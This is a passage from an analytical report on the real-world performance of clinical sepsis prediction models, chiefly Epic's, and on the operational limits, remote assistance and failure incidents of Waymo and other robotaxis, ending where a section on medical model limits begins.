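Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and has since redesigned it, so the early results now matter mainly to hospitals that have not switched. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. It was a logistic regression that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan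 Medicine patients* reports that Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked this against 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers worked out afterwards which patients had developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The software's AUC was 0.63.

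At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of all stays. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so 12% of the alerts were correct. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught. The remaining 183, who had not received antibiotics in time, made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

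Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team but not ordinary doctors and nurses, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. Jercich also reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic argued the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan's operations committee had picked 6, which is within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument. Michigan would have had about 38 alerts for each of them, which a hospital with enough staff might reasonably accept.

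There is also some evidence that the first version helped patients. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes a study by MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, in which patients got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the benefit may have come as much from how the hospital responded as from how well the model ranked patients.

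### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

Differences in how hospitals assign billing codes explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic had used these codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, but the same illness might be coded as sepsis at one hospital and as pneumonia at another. Epic fitted its model to billing data from three health systems, so the model would partly reproduce their coding habits.

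The definition of the outcome matters even when everyone codes carefully. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that hospitals would find less useful.

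Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the sepsis definition by testing Epic's redesigned model against three definitions on the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Under Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, 5,832 encounters involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. Under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94. Under the CDC's definition, there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85. A hospital's AUC can therefore differ from the developer's by about 0.09 solely because the two used different definitions of sepsis.

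A different mix of patients can also change the AUC, because ranking people by risk is easier when their risks vary widely. An emergency department sees both sprained ankles and septic shock, while nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model similarly did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

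A hospital's equipment affects the data a model receives. Two laboratory machines can give slightly different results for the same blood sample, and a bedside monitor that reports the pulse every minute will record higher peaks than a nurse who writes it down every four hours. Staff also have to match each of the model's inputs to a field in the local record. Dutta and colleagues treated a blank entry for oxygen support as meaning that the patient was breathing ordinary air. In a hospital where nurses often leave that field blank, the same rule would make some very ill patients look healthier than they are. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that such mismatches can reduce a model's performance for months before anyone notices.

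Care practices change the meaning of an input even when its value is correct. If doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they are worried about a patient, the order itself is a sign of danger. It is a much weaker sign at a hospital that tests everyone with a fever. A model trained at the first hospital would give too many patients at the second a high risk score.

This is also how a model can look accurate by recording what clinicians already suspect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied how far the first Epic model, whose inputs included antibiotics, depended on such clues. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan and calculated the AUC three times:

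- When they counted every score up to discharge, including those after the patient had met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.87.
- When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria, it was 0.62.
- When they also dropped every score that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it was 0.47, no better than chance.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed one of those orders before the patient met the criteria. Before any such order, the model flagged only one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

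Some of that last drop occurs simply because hospitals have less data on a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so a shortage of early data could account for more than half of the Epic model's loss. Still, a hospital could not have told from the Epic model's higher AUC by the usual measure that it would do slightly worse than the simple model when a warning would have been most useful.

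### The redesigned version

According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper came out. Epic released it in 2022. The new version adopted the Sepsis-3 definition and replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain the new version on data from their own past patients. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

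*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases left out |
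|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

These AUCs match or exceed Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 everywhere except Michigan, where the AUC is just below that range. The original version, which kept running in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems. The redesign was better at every site and every threshold.

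A hospital could not have predicted its own results from another hospital's. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. The model did best at the two systems where most cases of sepsis began in the emergency department.

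The last column shows a further limit. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care unless the laboratory had returned a complete blood count. They therefore had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, who made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of the total. The excluded patients were already septic within an hour of arrival, so a warning could not have come much earlier. But a hospital with a slow laboratory should expect the model to miss more of its cases than the reported sensitivity implies.

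The redesign also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, leaving out scores after the first antibiotic or blood culture order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but leaving out those after the first lactate order cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' overall conclusion that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinical recognition. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so neither study can count patients whose sepsis nobody ever treated, who are the people an early warning would help most.

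A more serious disagreement is about what counts as one prediction. The AUCs above were calculated per hospital stay, using the highest score from each stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the standard version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine near Boston. By stay, the AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 25. When the team instead evaluated each hour separately, using the highest score from the previous two hours to predict sepsis within the next eight, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to 4%.

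One argument against the usual method of evaluating sepsis models is that it is biased in the model's favour. For a patient with sepsis, the method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discarded any false alarms from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for only about five hours, which left little time for false alarms.

Other hospitals found a smaller gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis within 12 hours and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.84. Local training and the method of evaluation may each explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour and averaged them, so a model's result does not improve when its scores reflect that sepsis is most common soon after arrival. Nobody has run both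 methods on both kinds of model in the same hospital.

The right result for a hospital to use depends on what it does with the alert. The result by stay is reasonable for choosing patients for a watch list. If each alert sends a nurse to a bedside, the result by prediction is closer to what the nurse will experience. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only four to eight if they counted cases at any later point in the stay.

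Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a time, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same rule at Tufts, the hourly AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and silencing then hides the later, correct alert. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions should therefore test the silencing rule along with the model.

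### Other models in several hospitals

Epic also distributes a sepsis model for children that Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio developed. TechTarget reports on a 2026 study of the model covering 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York. The model identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct. When it did not raise an alert, the child was free of sepsis more than 99% of the time, but a model that never raised an alert would have done nearly as well, because only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis.

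Epic replied that the researchers had defined sepsis differently from the model, and that children in Atlanta had received fluids faster after a hospital there introduced the model. The difference in definitions could explain part of the shortfall, as it did for adults. The study also found that sensitivity was only 22% for Black children, but it had 189 cases in total, so estimates for smaller groups are uncertain.

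Models can also lose accuracy abroad. In a 2026 test of a neural network on intensive-care patients in Berlin, the AUC for predicting sepsis within six hours was 0.67, compared with 0.84 on American patients.

Sepsis Watch, which Duke Health in North Carolina developed, held up much better. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system quite unlike a university hospital (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). Wong, Currey and colleagues cite that test in listing Sepsis Watch among the models that generally had better reported performance than Epic's redesign. Emergency departments are the easiest setting for sepsis models, so the result is weaker evidence of how Sepsis Watch would do on a ward.

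Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates whether a patient is about to get worse for any reason, has performed better on average across hospitals than the company's sepsis model. Researchers at Northwell Health in New York combined 22 studies of Epic's models, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget reports that the index had an average AUC of 0.79, which none of the other models exceeded. The sepsis model averaged 0.65, but the researchers searched only for studies up to August 2025, before most evaluations of its redesigned version came out.

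An AUC of 0.79 may be enough to help patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes a study of the index in 11 New Jersey hospitals, where mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after they began using it. Rapid-response teams also attended many more of these patients, and the index could not have helped without them. Because the study compared mortality before and after the change, it can't rule out that other improvements in care contributed to the fall.

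### What a small hospital can find out

Because results vary so much, Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model on their own patients. The safest way is to run it silently at first, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. The software scores real patients, but staff don't see the scores, so the software can't distort the results by affecting anyone's treatment.

A hospital can detect some problems before any patient develops sepsis. If the laboratory sends lactate results under a code that the model's software does not recognise, that input will be blank for every patient on the first day. Within a week or two, the hospital can also see how many alerts each threshold would produce and judge whether its nurses could cope with them.

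Finding out how many cases the model catches takes much longer. Suppose a small hospital has the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, 20 of whom have sepsis, and the model flags 16 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. Specificity is much more certain, at 88% to 92%, because it is measured on the 980 patients without sepsis. The share of correct alerts is between about 9% and 22%. The hospital would know that most alerts are false, but not whether the model misses one case in twelve or two in five. Even if the model had flagged all 20, it could still miss up to about 15% of future cases, by the rule of three.

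Calibration is just as hard to estimate. The usual check divides the number of cases observed by the number the model predicted. The standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of cases observed. If the model had predicted exactly the 20 cases that occurred, the true ratio could be between about 0.65 and 1.55. The hospital could rule out that the model predicts twice everyone's true risk, but not that it overstates risk by 40%.

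To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 246 cases (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, an official US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 cases under Sepsis-3 in five and a half months, so they would need just over a year. Under the definition based on Medicare's measure, they had only 19 and would need about six years, by which time the patients, the treatments and probably the model would have changed.

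A hospital needs fewer cases to estimate the AUC than to estimate a threshold's sensitivity. Dutta and colleagues estimated the AUC at 0.86 to 0.92 using 102 cases from the two small hospitals, compared with 0.87 to 0.88 using 3,354 cases from the group's academic centres. A small hospital can therefore confirm fairly soon that the model ranks its patients well, but it will be much less certain how many cases a chosen threshold will miss.

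A small hospital can reduce the uncertainty in its estimate of the model's sensitivity by combining its own results with those of similar hospitals, as insurers do with credibility weighting. If it measures a sensitivity of 80%, comparable hospitals report 60% at the same threshold, and it gives its own result a weight of 0.3, its estimate is 66%. That weight should rise as its own cases accumulate. But the threshold needed for the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across the four large systems, so the hospital needs good reasons to think the others are comparable, such as a similar mix of patients, the same definition of sepsis and a laboratory that works at about the same speed.

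## Limiting where and how a driving system operates

A robotaxi company can try to keep its cars off flooded roads even if it can't predict how they would handle one. Some limits apply before a trip starts and rule out certain places or weather. Others apply during the trip, when software checks each planned movement, stops the car or sends a question to a person. A limit works only if the company has anticipated the problem and the car or staff detect it in time.

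### The operational design domain

The operational design domain of a Level 4 system might include city streets with speed limits of up to 45 mph, by day or night, in weather no worse than moderate rain. Waymo (2026) notes in a filing with California's utilities commission that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles posts a description of each company's domain on its website.

The description takes effect only once the company turns each entry into a condition that software or staff can check. Location is the easiest to check, because the car constantly tracks its position on its map and the routing software rejects any destination outside the boundary. Weather is harder, because someone has to choose the reading at which rain stops being moderate, and a forecast, a weather station and the car's own sensors may give different readings. If conditions move outside the domain during a trip,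 the car should leave the area or stop.

A domain fails when the developer has left out a condition that matters, or when a car is outside its domain and nothing detects this. But a company can narrow a domain within hours, so this is often the first response to a fault.

### Map and weather restrictions in the flooding recall

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at a lower speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form on which Waymo reported the defect. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek.

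Waymo narrowed its domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The company said in a statement printed in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) that this included limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. All 3,791 robotaxis had the new limits by the end of the day because Waymo owns them all. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the form.

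The interim limits did not keep the cars out of floodwater. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a Waymo ride that one of the newspaper's videographers took during a sudden storm in Atlanta later in May. The car got stuck three times, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. It also got stuck in the right-hand lane under a bridge while other cars were getting through on the left, where there was less water, and an agent had to reverse it out again. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta and said that one vehicle there had needed recovery and "a handful" of others had been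 held up.

Waymo said the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood advisory. It also said that these alerts are only one of its inputs, so the other inputs evidently gave too little warning as well. A weather restriction covers a whole district and has to take effect in advance, but water can collect under a single bridge within minutes. A burst water main comes with no weather warning, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to one.

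The Atlanta trip also suggests that the recall described the problem too narrowly. The reported defect concerned higher-speed roads, but this incident happened in a church car park. A car that enters a flood at normal speed has probably missed the water or misjudged its depth, which is a different fault from detecting it and carrying on. This is one passenger's account, and she may be wrong about the speed, but Waymo did not dispute that its cars had got stuck.

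By November, cars were also causing trouble by stopping for water. In a storm on 18 November, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions another that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. This time, Waymo reported having tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a registry of AI incidents.

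An earlier pause would have avoided the blocked lanes. But a company that stops service whenever heavy rain is forecast will strand passengers during many storms that cause no flooding, much as a hospital with a low alert threshold sends nurses to many patients who are well. Nobody outside Waymo can judge how well it weighs these risks, because the public learns about the cars that got stuck but not about the floods that the restrictions helped cars avoid.

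### Checking each planned movement

Once a car is on the road, a separate check such as Waymo's validation layer can reject a dangerous plan before the car carries it out. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns against relying on a single end-to-end system and says even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

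Waymo's layer is partly learned, so written rules give a clearer example. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
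3. Do not assume that others will give way, even if you have the right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

For the first rule, the model imagines a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind speeds up during its response time, then brakes only moderately. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is:

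d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

- d is the gap between the two cars, in metres. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.
- v is the speed of the car behind, and w is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- a is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking that the car behind will apply afterwards.
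- B is the most braking to expect from the car in front.

The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the car behind and 8 m/s² for the car in front:

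d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

That is about two seconds of driving. If the gap falls below 40.4 metres, the car behind has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If the car behind has already stopped, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this will never run into the car in front. It starts from a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response restores it or stops the car before a collision. The software can run the calculation for each nearby car separately and obey the strictest result. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the model's rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

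The proof holds only if its assumptions are true, and the car behind cannot know how good the other car's brakes are. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case the car behind hits it at about 6 m/s, or 14 mph. Assuming a higher value of B, the front car's maximum braking, prevents this but makes the required gap longer. With no upper limit on B, the formula treats every car in front as stationary and requires a gap of 65 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because the choice determines how much risk everyone on the road accepts.

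A more basic weakness is that a rule can't enforce anything it doesn't encode. The formula contains speeds, braking rates and a response time, but nothing about whether a car may be on that piece of road. Suppose a crew has closed a lane with cones and parked a truck 200 metres beyond them. The truck is stationary, so w is zero and the required gap is 65 metres. A car that passes between the cones at 20 m/s satisfies the rule and can drive 135 metres through the work zone before it must brake for the truck. If there is no truck and the car steers around the cones, this rule never applies.

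The same gap can cause trouble with police. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in November 2026, shortly before California's freeway ban, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The following-distance formula treats such a patrol car as just a slow vehicle, and an open lane beside it as a legitimate way past.

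Adding the missing rule solves only part of the problem. Waymo says its validation layer covers traffic laws, so it may well contain a rule against entering closed roads. But to apply such a rule, the system has to work out from cones, signs and flashing lights that a road is closed. The San Antonio car had a different problem, because it detected the hazard and still went on.

### Coming to a safe stop

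When a driving system cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop. A broken sensor, a lost connection, or weather outside its operating domain can trigger this. The car then looks for the safest place it can reach, such as a parking space or the shoulder of a freeway. If it can't steer, it may have to stop in its lane.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request for help. Several other companies gave Markey similar assurances. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, objects that these assurances assume the car can get off the road without human guidance. The objection is fair for the situations in which a car most needs help, because a system that cannot choose a lane may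 also be unable to choose a place to stop.

A safe stop can fail if the car stops in the wrong place. The software in the Atlanta car was right to pull over, but it chose a flooded car park, which had the same hazard it was stopping to avoid. A stop can also protect the passengers while endangering other people. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anything, so a system that measures only its own collision risk will rate a stop in front of an ambulance as a success.

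A company's cars would hardly move if they made a full safe stop at every uncertainty, so a car usually sends a question to a person before stopping.

### Advice from a distance

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents answer specific requests from the driving system rather than watching the cars continuously. The system can use or reject their answers. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, allowing them to take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

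An event in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how advice can make a car's behaviour worse. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, gives the sequence from video evidence:

1. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.
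2. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars on the bus's side of the road drove past it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, on the Waymo's side. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed.

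Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating this case and others in which Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin, a problem that had already led to a recall in December. The car had acted correctly until a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The agent was in Michigan, although politicians have criticised Waymo for using staff in the Philippines. A slow connection is unlikely to explain the error, because the bus's stop arms were out both before the car sent its question and after the agent answered.

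All seven companies that replied to Markey said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the Austin event as a reason to doubt this. A driving system can easily reject advice that conflicts with something it measures well, such as "go ahead" when a pedestrian is in front of the car. When it sends a question because its own estimate is uncertain, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

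In a made-up example, the software estimates a 90% chance that the bus is active, and agents get such questions wrong 2% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the probability that the bus is active falls to (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 16%. Software that acts on the more likely possibility will drive on. If the developer instead lets the car pass only when the probability is below 1%, one "No" is not enough. A second, independent "No" would lower it to about 0.4%. The stricter rule would protect children better, but the company would need more staff and its cars would wait longer.

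### Staffing and delay

Markey's office asked the companies how long a signal takes to travel between a car and a remote agent. The table combines the office's findings with statements from Waymo, Aurora and May Mobility. A dash means the office published no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | – | About 70 on duty for 3,000 cars; half of the workforce is abroad |
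| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | In Michigan; cannot drive the car |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | In the US |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | – | In the US |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | In the US |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | In Texas and Pennsylvania; cannot drive the truck |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | In the US; can drive the car at up to 10 mph |

These delays matter most for remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent limit for advice. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers five metres in 250 milliseconds, which could be enough to hit someone. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car that has stopped at a junction.

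A stopped car can wait far longer for an agent to become free than for the signal to travel between them. The figures in the table don't include the wait for an agent, which depends on how often cars need help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often that happens. Waymo's published numbers work out to about 43 cars for each agent on duty. That may be enough agents on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times.

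### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first requested confirmation and waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

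Signals started to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. In its filing, Waymo reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion.

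After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to retrieve it. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks did so 62 times and first responders twice. There were more than 1,500 stops, though KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both gave that figure as the number of robotaxis that had stalled. Only about half that many cars were in the area.

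The effects on emergency services were still serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Another Waymo blocked a street that a fire crew needed. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city acknowledges that its records weren't designed to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

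A remote team can quickly run out of capacity, as a simple calculation shows. Waymo has not published its request rates, so only the approximate numbers of agents and cars here are real, and the other inputs are assumptions. If 70 agents each take half a minute per request, they can handle 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, 50 arrive every minute, and the agents are busy just over a third of the time. Now suppose a power failure leaves 800 of the cars needing an answer after every five minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, those cars would send 160 requests a minute and the other 2,200 would send 37, for a total of 197, which is more than the agents can handle. A queue would build up until each request took about 2.6 minutes, including the wait, and about a third of the 800 cars would be stopped at any moment.

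Doubling the number of agents would remove this queue, as would changing the software so that the affected cars needed help half as often. Unlike on an ordinary day, the same event affects hundreds of cars at once, as flooding does in a storm. Dark signals were within the operational design domain, so the domain would not have ruled out this situation. A domain describes the conditions around one car, but doesn't cover how many cars might need help at the same time.

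This calculation leaves out traffic, which made things worse. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports his view. The software still contributed by sending so many requests about signals it could nearly always handle. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, so even a prompt decision to stop taking passengers would not have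 cleared the streets immediately.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Both changes address the cause of the queue, but only for power cuts. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

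At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. It also would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to have a human answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The hotline had already failed in a smaller emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

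### Driver monitoring in privately owned cars

Carmakers rely heavily on drivers to limit where and how driver assistance operates. Drivers can often switch the system on in places or weather it wasn't designed for, so the maker needs some way to tell whether the driver is paying attention.

Driver monitoring uses a steering-wheel sensor that detects the pull of the driver's hands, a camera that follows the head and eyes, or both. If the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road for too long, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings. If the driver still does not respond, the car may slow down, and some systems then temporarily lock the driver out of the assistance.

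Monitoring fails because it measures only signs of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, and some drivers have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand. A camera is harder to cheat, but it can't detect whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it.

A driver has little time to react when an assistance system fails to brake. Suppose the system is keeping the 40-metre gap from the earlier example when the car in front brakes. By the following-distance formula, a driver who takes two seconds to respond instead of half a second needs a gap of 91 metres. Monitoring the driver cannot make up that difference, because a system that gave a warning for every half-second glance at a mirror would give warnings all the time. Monitoring can do more about longer lapses, such as those behind many of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA investigated.

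A remote agent's task is easier in one respect because the car usually waits for an answer and the agent doesn't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But Waymo's 3,000 cars share about 70 agents, while each private car has its own driver. In a power cut, 800 drivers can deal with 800 dark signals at the same time, whereas Waymo's cars may have to wait for an agent.

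## Limiting what a medical model is used for

Medical developers rarely have a control as direct as a robotaxi company's ability to close a road to its whole fleet with one change to a map. They can state what a model is for and build some of those limits into the software, but hospital staff decide what to do with the output and can cross a written limit without noticing.

### Written and enforced limits

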